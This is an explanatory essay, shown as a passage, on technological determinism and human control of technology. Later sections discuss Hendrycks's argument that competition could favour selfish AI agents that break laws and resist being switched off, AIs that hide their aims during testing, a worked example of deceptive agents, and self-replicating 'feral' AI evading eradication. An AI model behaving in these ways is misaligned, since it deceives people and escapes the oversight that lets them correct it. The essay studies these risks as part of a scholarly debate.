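# Hard technological determinism and whether technology escapes human control

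## What hard technological determinism claims

Hard technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that societies have to adapt to whatever it brings, and that human choice cannot significantly alter its course. Many who hold this view also predict that people will eventually be unable to control machines, because machines change faster than living things. The English writer Samuel Butler published that prediction in 1863, and novelists, engineers and philosophers have often returned to it since.

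Historians of technology have mostly given up hard technological determinism. Martin, reviewing Smith and Marx's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of thirteen essays on the question, found it hard to name any historian of technology who subscribes to the strict version. The view is still common outside that profession. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) describes it as the dominant outlook in computing, where people presuppose a future shaped by AI and many critics try only to moderate or delay the harm.

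Karl Marx started the modern debate when he wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that scholars still dispute whether Marx meant that technology by itself fixes the social order. The term "technological determinism" probably goes back to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), who argued that working with machines changes how people think.

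### Two claims under one name

Technological determinism combines two claims. The *autonomy thesis* is that human decisions do not steer technology's development, and the *social-effects thesis* is that a society's technology fixes its institutions and values. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, describes the view as combining much the same two assumptions. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, treat them as a theory of technology and a theory of society, and for each theory they discuss a case that fits only that one.

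The stirrup illustrates the social-effects thesis. Before riders had stirrups, a warrior who swung a sword too hard or lunged with a spear was likely to fall off the horse. Stirrups held riders in place, so they could fight at full force. The historian Lynn White argued that this led to feudalism, because fighting this way required armour, war horses and long training, and society had to reorganise to support a landed class of mounted warriors. The argument does not assume that the stirrup was bound to be invented. A lone tinkerer might have hit on it by luck.

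MacKenzie and Wajcman think White's account works better as a parable than as history. The stirrup may have brought feudalism to the Franks, but it had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Other conditions had to be in place, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth.

The steamboat illustrates the autonomy thesis. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his collaborator Dorothy Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" Their evidence was multiple invention, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time, as often happens. If they were right, no individual decision mattered much to whether steamboats would exist. But it would not follow that steamboats determine a society's form of government, and a society could still choose how to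 use them.

The two claims are easy to conflate, though, because a culture that technology doesn't control seems free to steer technology in whatever direction it prefers, in which case technology isn't autonomous. A defender of the autonomy thesis therefore has to explain what stops the culture from steering it. Possible answers include technology's control over institutions, competition between societies, and the fact that only some devices are physically possible.

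MacKenzie and Wajcman seem right to judge the two halves of technological determinism differently. They find partial truth in the thesis that technology has social effects, since it plainly matters to how people live together, but they reject the idea that technology changes independently of society and then affects it from outside.

### Hard and soft determinism

The usual distinction between hard and soft determinism comes from Smith and Leo Marx's volume. Webster (2017) reports in *Questioning Technological Determinism through Empirical Research* that a hard determinist attributes agency to technology itself and holds that it causes social change independently of social constraints. A soft determinist agrees that technology drives social change but sees it as one influence among several, mixed with economic, political and cultural ones.

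The soft version is perhaps too easy to accept, since almost nobody denies that technology is one influence among others. People disagree only about how large an influence it is in a given case. Even the economist Robert Heilbroner, a well-known determinist, moved toward this view. In 1967 he made the already qualified claim that technology develops in a single direction only under capitalism, because nobody is in charge of the market. When Smith and Leo Marx reprinted the essay, Heilbroner added a new chapter that retreated to soft determinism, with technology and society acting on each other. Martin calls this the standard position.

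The same system can also look like a case of soft determinism at one time and hard determinism at another. The historian Thomas Hughes, another contributor, used the word "momentum" for the inertia that large technological systems build up as they age. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blog review that takes its title from the book, explains that social choices account for most of what happens to a system while it is young, but the determinist description fits better once it is mature. If Hughes is right, there is no single answer to whether technology in general is beyond human choice, because the answer depends on how mature a system is.

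### Bimber's three readings

In the same volume, the political scientist Bruce Bimber complained that scholars used "technological determinism" for quite different ideas, and he distinguished three of them.

On what Bimber calls the "normative" reading, the people who make and run technology judge their work by efficiency and productivity, and no longer by wider ethical or political standards. Technology dominates society in the sense that its standards displace the others. Bimber thought this was the most common meaning of "technological determinism".

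The law-based or "nomological" reading is much stricter. It holds that the state of technology so far and the laws of nature allow only one future course of social change, in which each development leads inevitably to the next.

According to the unintended consequences reading, technology is at least partly beyond human control because even careful and responsible people produce effects they did not foresee and cannot control.

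Bimber argued that only the law-based reading deserves the name, because a theory called technological determinism ought to be both technological and deterministic. When engineers put efficiency above everything else, the cause lies in human attitudes, which could in principle change. When a new product has side effects that nobody predicted, this shows that people are bad at prediction, but it doesn't show that only one outcome was possible. Bimber also restricted "technology" to artefacts, meaning physical devices. Anyone who counts the organisation of production as technology is including society among the causes, and so is no longer claiming that technology is the only cause.

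Bimber tested Karl Marx's theory of history against this standard. He concluded that any theory that met it would be implausible, and advised dropping the word "determinism" from the debate.

In *Determining technology*, the philosopher Gregory Morgan Swer (2014) grants that Bimber's definition may be the precise one but objects that hardly anyone has ever held the view it describes. He says Bimber has built "an analytic tool that no one can use". According to Swer, most so-called determinists use the word as historians do, for something that shapes, limits or decides, without claiming anything about laws of nature. Webster objects separately that Bimber's argument assumes an answer to whether technology can have any autonomy.

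Swer's objection about usage is a good one, but it does not refute Bimber's logic. Bimber's advice has a further problem when the question is control. A society may lose control of its technology if its engineers answer only to efficiency, or if it cannot foresee what its inventions will do. Either can happen without a law of history, and is no less worrying if it is not called technological determinism.

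### Views that resemble it

*Physical determinism* is the thesis that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Human decisions are among the causes and effects it covers. Suppose a parliament bans a weapon and, because of the ban, nobody builds it. A physical determinist can accept that the ban worked and add that earlier events caused it. A hard technological determinist has to say that the ban will fail or will make no important difference. Hard technological determinism could also be true if physical determinism were false, since inventions might still arrive and spread even if physics contained real chance. Swer attributes much of the confusion over the term to writers who mix the physicist's sense of "determinism" with the historian's.

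*Fatalism* is the belief that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does. But hard technological determinists usually think that outcomes come about through what people do. Ogburn and Thomas, for example, thought that if one inventor gave up on the steamboat, another would succeed. This makes determinism easier to test than fatalism, because someone can check whether a rival was close behind.

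Philosophers call the view that tools are neutral *instrumentalism*. An instrumentalist holds that moral and political questions arise only when people put a device to use, and that the users decide. Swer points out that many determinists also regard technology as value-neutral but reject the assumption that users are in charge. A person can also deny that technology is neutral without being a determinist. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the New York builder Robert Moses designed roads to make travel easier for some kinds of people and harder for others. If that is true, the roads were political because a person chose their design.

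Sociologists who hold that society constructs its technology reject the autonomy thesis outright. Their favourite example is the bicycle. The encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* describes how, in the nineteenth century, a model with a large front wheel competed with the design now in use. These sociologists argue that the present design won because people came to see the bicycle as transport and no longer mainly as sport, and that an inner drive towards efficiency played no part.

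According to the same entry, defenders reply that the autonomy thesis is about the whole technological system, so the fate of one device is irrelevant. This reply protects the thesis from counterexamples such as the bicycle, but it is then hard to see how examples such as the steamboat can support it.

Van de Poel also criticises the constructivists. Their best-known model gives no independent role to technical knowledge or to what is feasible at a given time, as though groups of people could settle on any design they liked. Van de Poel thinks it is better to see technology and society as evolving together, with neither fully determining the other. On this view, some technologies become very hard to change, but at least partly for social reasons, such as sunk costs, complicated organisations and people who want to protect their power.

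### Four kinds of control

"Control" is as ambiguous as "determinism". Controlling a technology means being able to foresee what it will do, choose whether to adopt it, correct it in use, and give it up. People can lose any one of these abilities and keep the others.

A city that laid sewers in the nineteenth century chose to have them, and its engineers can still repair and extend them. But the city can't give them up without rebuilding itself or accepting cholera. The operator of a machine-learning system may be in the reverse position, able to switch the system off but with little idea of what it will do next. Such systems go on adapting beyond their original programming, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as an obstacle to prediction.

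In 1980 David Collingridge argued that these losses tend to come in a particular order, a problem now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. Early in a technology's life, society can still shape or refuse it but does not know what its effects will be. Later the effects are plain, but by then the technology is embedded in daily life, and investors and developers have interests to defend. Collingridge's remedy was to make innovation easier to correct and to reverse, in effect protecting these two kinds of control because a third, foresight, is unreliable. Van de Poel similarly suggests delaying the point at which a technology becomes locked in, and using the time to experiment with it and learn.

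Whether humans control technology also depends on who is supposed to have the control, because the claim can be true of each person's small choices and false of everybody's choices taken together. *Autonomous Technology* gives the example of a person who freely picks one computer program over another but has no say in whether computing goes on advancing. The French thinker Jacques Ellul built a theory on this gap between individual choice and the overall course of technology.

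### The argument that humans cannot keep control

The full case for losing control goes like this:

1. Technology evolves: new devices descend from older ones with changes, and some survive while others disappear.
2. It evolves faster than living things do, human beings included.
3. It follows a fixed path, which human choice does not set.
4. Competition forces people to adopt what it produces, because those who refuse lose to those who accept.
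5. Machines come to act on their own.
6. So humans cannot keep control of technology.

The conclusion hardly depends on one of the five premises, that technology evolves. Even if technology does not evolve in any sense a biologist would recognise, it could still change quickly, in a fixed order, under competitive pressure. The comparison with evolution matters as a possible explanation of the speed and the order, so anyone who can establish those in another way does not need it.

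The premise about speed is relevant, but it does not by itself show that people lose control of machines. Human bodies change slowly, but people also govern machines through laws, institutions, training and other machines, all of which can change within a few years. The conclusion follows only if some necessary part of governing cannot speed up. This may be true of human reaction time, the length of a working day or the time a legislature needs to reach agreement. Speed does the most damage to foresight and correction, because the faster a technology spreads, the less time society has to act between learning what it does and finding it entrenched.

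A fixed order of invention would not put technology beyond human control either, because a society could still consider each invention and reject it. Competition removes that option, through a mechanism that the political scientist Allan Dafoe has worked out. It would do so even if the order were accidental, since rivals would force each other to adopt whatever was available. So the determinist conclusion depends much more on competition than on a fixed order.

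It is also easy to overstate how fixed technology's path is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe, credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints on the future, such as the physical and energy limits on AI systems with bodies. But it faults determinism for understating how institutions and interests shape what gets built. Such limits rule out some futures without determining which of the others will happen.

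The premise that machines will act on their own has to mean that they will act in ways people can neither correct nor stop, because even a thermostat acts on its own and people still control it. On this reading, people would be unable to correct the machines in use, and perhaps unable to give them up once they are running. But people could still decline to build such machines, unless competition leaves them no choice.

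Competition alone, if it is strong enough, would take away people's power to choose a technology and their power to give it up. To show that people lack control in all four senses, a determinist must also show that machines resist correction and explain why foresight fails. Because the conclusion is that people cannot control technology, competition must always penalize refusal. If it does so only most of the time, the argument supports only the weaker claim that control is difficult, which a soft determinist would accept.

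People do accept some of the premises and reject others. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of an imaginary country ban machines because they become convinced that machines are developing into a race that would replace humankind. The ban makes sense only if no competitor would take advantage of it. In van de Poel's account, technological optimists agree with the pessimists that technology is autonomous and determines what happens to society, but they expect progress from it, so the loss of control doesn't trouble them. The pessimists often recommend that people abandon modern technology altogether. This is strange advice from a hard determinist, because people who can abandon a technology still have one of the four kinds of control.

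## Whether technology evolves as living things do

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" (reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). Butler argued that machines form a kingdom of their own, which has developed from the lever. He thought the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct, like the great reptiles. He also argued that some machines had useless parts left over from their ancestors. His example in *Erewhon*, published nine years later, was the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which once kept the hot bowl off the table.

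Machines do not breed, and in the letter Butler conceded that they were "entirely dependent upon man" to continue their kind, though he thought this might change. In "The Book of the Machines", the part of *Erewhon* that grew out of the letter, a fictional professor gives a better answer. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. People might be the reproductive organs of machines in the same way. The comparison is fair as far as reproduction goes, but engineers usually plan the machines they make, which bees do not do for clover.

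Butler thought that people were coming to depend on machines too heavily to give them up, and that every day more people were spending their lives tending machines. In the letter he urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, their servitude to machines had already begun. The professor in *Erewhon* estimates that people who lost every tool, down to knives and clothing, would die out within six weeks. The Erewhonians destroy only the inventions of the previous 271 years.

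Butler was a satirist, and he also argued the other side. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs. Butler had tried out this idea in an 1865 article, where he called the human being a "machinate mammal". On that view, depending on machines is no more servitude than depending on one's legs. Even if Butler's first argument is right, it shows only that people cannot give up machinery as a whole. They might still choose between machines and correct the ones they have.

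Butler wrote in the letter that "subservience to the use of man" had done among machines what natural selection did among plants and animals. The evolution he describes is therefore closer to selective breeding, since people copy the machines that serve them, much as a farmer breeds from the best sheep. Butler nevertheless expected machines to end up in charge, and his argument doesn't depend on any machine seeking power. People adopt each machine because it helps them, and eventually they can't do without the machines as a whole. Butler even supposed that people would be comfortable, because the machines would still need looking after and would treat people as kindly as people treat horses.

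### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated what natural selection requires, and his answer made no reference to DNA. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his three conditions:

- *Variation*: the members of a population differ from one another.
- *Inheritance*: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect reproduction.
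- *Differential reproduction*: some variants leave more offspring than others.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Browsers meet all three conditions. They varied in whether they had tabs, pop-up blockers or support for extensions. Programmers build each release of a browser by modifying the one before, so it inherits features from that release. Browsers also spread at different rates, as users downloaded Google's Chrome and abandoned Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022.

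But each step happened in a way that has little parallel among animals. Programmers added tabs because they expected users to like them. Microsoft rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on the code that underlies Chrome, as if a declining species had taken over its rival's organs. And when Netscape was losing the market in 1998, it published its source code, which other programmers later used to build Firefox, a successful browser.

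AI models pass the same test:

1. Models vary in their size, training data and behaviour, and companies adapt copies of one model to different jobs.
2. Models inherit. A developer can copy a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and train the copy further. A developer who starts from scratch still reuses earlier architectures and data, and Hendrycks argues that this is enough, because the condition asks only for similarity.
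3. Models spread at different rates, because companies copy and imitate the ones that users adopt and drop the rest.

What counts as an offspring is less clear. A popular model may run as thousands of identical copies, none of which has descendants, while the company's engineers build its successor. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by producing slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

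Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and they leave open where new variants come from and who or what selects among them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but not perfect, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Empires that grow at different rates are a marginal case because they have no distinct offspring. AI also looks marginal in some respects. Computers copy files almost without error, so most useful variation has to come from deliberate changes.

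An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes it possible to see what deliberate changes do:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The expectation term, E, measures how far successors differ from their parents on average, weighting each parent by its number of successors.

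Hendrycks appeals to Price's equation because it contains no biology and so applies to AI. It does apply, but it also shows that a trait can become rarer while selection favours it, if somebody redesigns the offspring. Suppose that half the AI agents in a population deceive their users, and that each deceiver leaves three successors while each honest agent leaves one. If the copies are faithful, the share of deceivers rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If developers instead retrain the deceivers' successors and cure half of them, selection still adds 25 percentage points, but retraining subtracts 37.5, so the share falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

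### Arthur, Blackmore and Kelly

The economist W. Brian Arthur thought that Darwin's mechanism explained how existing devices improve but not where radically new ones come from. Nobody could have arrived at the jet engine by selecting among slightly different piston engines. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur proposed that technologies evolve by combination instead. Every technology is made of parts that are themselves technologies, and the most basic parts exploit some natural phenomenon, such as the steady vibration of a quartz crystal. Inventors combine existing technologies and use newly discovered phenomena to make new ones, which can then become parts of later technologies.

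Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated the evolution of technology on a computer in 2006. Their program wired simple logic circuits together at random, kept any combination that met a need on a list, and made it available as a component for later circuits. It eventually produced circuits that could add eight-bit numbers. The complicated circuits appeared only when the program had first built circuits for simpler needs, which it could use as parts.

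Combination explains big jumps, which gradual selection does not, but it also gives an invention many parents from unrelated lines. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin used biologists' methods for tracing species to study the history of musical instruments. Instrument makers had copied their rivals' features and gone back to old designs, so a branching family tree described the history badly. Biology has some borrowing too, since bacteria exchange genes. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but argue that natural selection weakens as borrowing increases. If every manufacturer copies a good feature within a year, the line that had it first gains little from it.

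Arthur's theory only partly supports hard determinism. It implies that existing technology restricts what people can invent next. But in the theory people still decide which problems to work on, and Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs used in the simulation.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in "The Third Replicator" (2010), arguing that digital information was becoming a third replicator because machines had begun to copy, vary and select it without human help. A replicator is information that gets copied with variations, only some of which survive. In Blackmore's account, the first replicator was genes and the second was memes, Richard Dawkins's name for the skills, stories and habits that people copy from each other.

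This adds to Butler's account a point at which machines would no longer depend on people to reproduce. It also suggests a practical test, which is to find out who or what does the copying, varying and selecting. Blackmore's examples included programs that write poetry and programs that recommend books. But a company decides what its recommendation program should aim for, so a machine may do the selecting while people still set the standard. The test should therefore also cover who set the standard.

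Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, applied the idea to technology as a whole. *What Technology Wants* (2010) uses the word "technium" for the entire connected system of tools and the laws, institutions and ideas that go with them. Kelly used "wants" roughly as a gardener does when saying that a plant wants light. He meant that the technium's structure gives it tendencies, including towards complexity, diversity, specialisation and sentience, not that it has conscious wishes.

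Kelly's version comes closest to the autonomy thesis, because in it the tendencies belong to the system and individual inventors carry them out. But listing tendencies does not show that anything enforces them. Millions of people who each choose a slightly more specialised tool will also produce a tendency towards specialisation, and it would stop if they chose differently. Kelly tried to show that something does enforce the tendencies, mainly with evidence of multiple invention.

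Kelly also noted that technologies, unlike species, hardly ever die out. He looked up the farm tools on a page of an 1890s American mail-order catalogue and found that somebody was still making each of them. A craftsman with a drawing can also revive a tool that nobody has made for centuries, whereas extinct animals do not come back. A society can therefore return to a technology it has abandoned more easily than a determinist might expect, though it can't necessarily give up one it has adopted more easily.

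### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks has given the most careful recent version of Butler's prediction. He rests it on two main claims: that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Written out with the supporting steps, the argument runs:

1. AI agents will vary, inherit traits and spread at different rates, so natural selection will act on them.
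2. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong enough to weaken or override safety measures.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The conditions that lead animals and people to help each other will not lead AIs to help people.
5. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people may lose control of them.

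Here, behaviour is "selfish" in a technical sense if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, has more offspring of his own, though he knows nothing about genetics.

Hendrycks supports the second step by pointing out that AI developers have already traded control for performance. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned by playing against itself and was far stronger and more versatile, but nobody could tell from its code why it chose a move. Hendrycks expects the same pressure to shape how AIs behave. A company whose AI never breaks the law has fewer options than one whose AI breaks it whenever the expected fine is smaller than the profit. A system embedded in daily operations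 is also more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

The fourth step matters because evolution does sometimes produce altruism. Hendrycks finds that each of the main explanations for altruism depends on something people would lack. Reciprocity would benefit AIs only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours help when relatedness multiplied by the benefit exceeds the cost, and AIs would be more closely related to each other than to people. Selection between groups favours those that cooperate, but AI-only groups might do better than mixed ones. Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent systems would automatically be more moral, since this assumes that moral truths exist, that acting on them would be good for people and that AIs would choose to do so.

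Hendrycks is not a hard determinist. He thinks worldwide coordination could stop the competition. He also recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is a forecast of what happens if nobody does these things well enough.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that "natural selection" changes meaning between the first step and the third. The first step is true of any selection, including a breeder's, while the third is true only of blind selection, where no one chooses which individuals reproduce. Generations of strict selection have made many dogs meek and obedient, because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

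Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Hendrycks discusses the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, but says it has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether evolution occurs. But it greatly affects which traits evolve, which is what the whole argument is about.

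 The dispute therefore turns on Hendrycks's second step, and on whether competition can force human breeders to produce what none of them wants.

Boudry and Friederich cite civil aviation and nuclear power as evidence that competition need not erode safety. Both became much safer while companies competed, because passengers avoided dangerous airlines, courts imposed damages and governments set standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but they are a weaker guide to AI. A plane crash is easy to see and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system's faults may be hard to see and may harm people who never bought the system.

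The two philosophers acknowledge some differences. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and engineers do not understand the inner workings of a modern AI model as well as they understand those of a plane. The philosophers reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, and that this was still breeding even though it sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned out poisonous.

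A harder case is an AI that works out what its breeders are looking for and hides its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. Their answer is only partly convincing, because testers who judge by behaviour cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only during tests, and an accident of training could produce the second kind without any earlier selection for selfishness. But Boudry and Friederich are right that for deceit to build up over many generations, something would have to reward it in each one.

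Domesticated things can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The reply also doesn't address Butler's original argument. He assumed that people would select machines for their usefulness, and concluded that people would still become dependent on them.

### How people could lose control of the selection

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher argued in *Evolvable AI* that domestication might not last. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an existing example of an ecosystem. Parasites and arms races have evolved there, though safely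 inside a closed system.

The dispute is partly about how close current methods come to evolving as living things do. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that success here means a high score on two sets of programming tasks that people chose. Boudry is right that people set the criterion, so the process is still a form of selective breeding.

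The biologists' main objection is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not affect whether people could control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that this selection would make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry answers that chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is poor because a chess program's skill is limited to chess, and the worry is about systems that can understand the people testing them. Boudry's more general point, that ability does not bring a desire for power, is stronger. Breeders can also select directly for obedience, as they did with dogs.

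Control over copying is another weak point. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify it, and some people will select for addictive content, the ability to get past filters or usefulness in attacks. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, which is how medieval farmers produced their crops. That description seems right, but it is less reassuring than he suggests, because each breeder could control one line without anyone controlling the whole population.

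Selection would become fully blind only if several conditions held together. AI systems would have to copy themselves without anyone's approval and obtain the computing power to keep running. Their copies would have to differ in ways that later copies inherited. Their spread would have to depend on how well they found resources and avoided deletion, rather than on whether people liked them. All this would have to continue for many generations. Most computer viruses copy themselves but do not evolve in this way because, as Boudry and Friederich note, they have no source of variation.

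Boudry expects some AI systems to "go feral" eventually, through an accident or through malice. Eradicating them would be difficult, because any imperfect attempt would spare the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one between viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions as an exception that human hunters, who were far more intelligent than their prey, drove large animals to extinction, but he answers that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs working for people. This assumes that the domesticated AIs stay obedient and capable enough.

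The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this principle leaves out what people lose by doing without a technology, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. A ban would need a threshold that regulators can check, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable test of how far a deployed system can evolve. They say regulators cannot enforce the line between breeder and ecosystem as it stands.

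People could also lose control of selection without it becoming blind. If AI systems designed their own successors, they might choose traits with more foresight than any human breeder. Boudry and Friederich use this possibility to argue that blind selection will matter less as intelligence increases. They may be right, but in that case humans would no longer be doing the selecting.

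## Whether technology changes faster than living things

The argument that humans will lose control of machines relies on machines changing faster than living things. People long thought this too obvious to check, but *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), by the anthropologist Charles Perreault, gives examples of slow technological change and fast biological change. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept small stone tools called microliths for more than 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700. The beaks of finches in the Galápagos Islands change from one year to the next. Perreault found no systematic comparison of the two rates, so he made one.

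### Measuring change in darwins

Anyone who wants to compare an arrowhead with a beak needs a unit that works for both. Perreault used the *darwin*, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined. One darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of the trait at the start and the end, ln is the natural logarithm, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Using logarithms measures proportional change, so a doubling over the same period counts the same for a mouse and a building.

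Suppose the potters of a village make pots with walls 6 millimetres thick, and a century later their successors make them 6.6 millimetres thick. The natural logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.0953 and a century is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is 953 darwins. The number is large because the calculation extends a century of change over a million years, and such change never lasts that long.

The unit can mislead when we compare rates measured over different intervals. The same 10 per cent change would give a rate of about 95,300 darwins if it took one year, and 95 if it took a thousand years. *Fluctuating selection*, a paper on adaptation in variable environments, reports that the amount of change in a trait hardly depends on how long biologists wait before measuring it again, so the measured rate falls as the interval grows.

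Perreault gives two reasons why measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals. First, a long interval averages over fast spells, slow spells and reversals. Second, a trait has to keep working, which limits how much it can change. A beak can grow only so far, while the time that its growth is divided by can increase without limit.

Measurement error adds to the effect. If careless sampling makes two identical populations appear to differ by 1 per cent, the apparent rate of change is roughly 10,000 darwins over a year but only 10 over a thousand years. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, tested how much this matters by shuffling the amounts of change in five biological datasets, pairing them with the wrong intervals. The rates still fell over longer intervals, almost exactly as before. In the largest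 dataset, a model fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6 per cent of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9 per cent for a model fitted to the real data.

So it is unfair to compare telephones over ten years with horses over a million, because the telephones would seem to change faster even if both were changing in the same way. The same illusion affects comparisons between periods of history. Archaeologists usually measure change in recent objects over shorter intervals, and Perreault thinks this is at least partly why technology seems to speed up towards the present.

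### Arrowheads against animals

Perreault collected 573 rates of change from artefacts, most of them North American, and 503 from living and fossil animals. The plain averages were 4,709 darwins for the artefacts and 3,187 for the animals, but these mix short intervals with long ones, and the measured rate falls as the interval gets longer. Perreault therefore fitted a line relating rate to interval for each group and compared the two lines at the same interval.

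| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Typical change in an artefact | Typical change in an animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| A thousand years | 349 | 61 | 42% | 6% |

The percentages come from working backwards through the formula. A thousand years is 0.001 million years, so 349 darwins gives a logarithmic change of 0.349. Since e to the power 0.349 is about 1.42, a typical artefact's dimension has changed by 42 per cent. For animals, the same steps give a logarithmic change of 0.061 and a ratio of 1.06, which is a change of 6 per cent.

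Artefacts and animals change by the same amount over a month, and artefacts change only slightly more over a year. The gap widens over longer periods. When the interval becomes a thousand times longer, the accumulated change (in logarithms) becomes about 16 times larger for artefacts but only about 4 times larger for animals. Even artefacts change far less than they would at a steady rate. If a three-centimetre arrowhead kept lengthening at the one-year rate for a thousand years, it would be longer than a quarter of the distance to the Moon.

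The thousand-year comparison is also the most reliable, because O'Meara and Beaulieu's point about error applies most to short intervals, and bad sampling could produce a gap as small as the one between 1.5 and 2.2 per cent. The archaeological record is also biased in the other direction. It probably misses some of the fastest changes, because when a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people changed their habits or other people replaced them. When Perreault repeated the comparison per generation, counting 20 years as a human generation, artefacts changed faster over every interval, including short ones.

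Perreault, however, measured the size of objects: the length and width of projectile points, the thickness of pots and window glass, the diameter of clay pipe stems, and the length of houses. These measurements don't show how complex or powerful an object was, or what people could do with it. A longer arrowhead is not necessarily a better one, and the study counted both increases and decreases in size as change. Perreault says it is unclear whether the result extends to social norms and institutions, or how it compares with the performance of modern information technology, and those are the two things a determinist most needs to compare.

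### Why pop songs seem to keep pace with moths

In 2020 a team led by Ben Lambert of Imperial College London published what looks like the opposite result. They found that modern culture changed about as fast as many of the animal populations they compared it with. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the team studied 17,094 songs from the American charts and 2,210 car models, both from roughly the second half of the twentieth century, as well as 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890 and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the share of a novel given to grief, then compared the rates of change with those from well-known field studies of wild animals, including Darwin's finches, a snail and the scarlet tiger moth.

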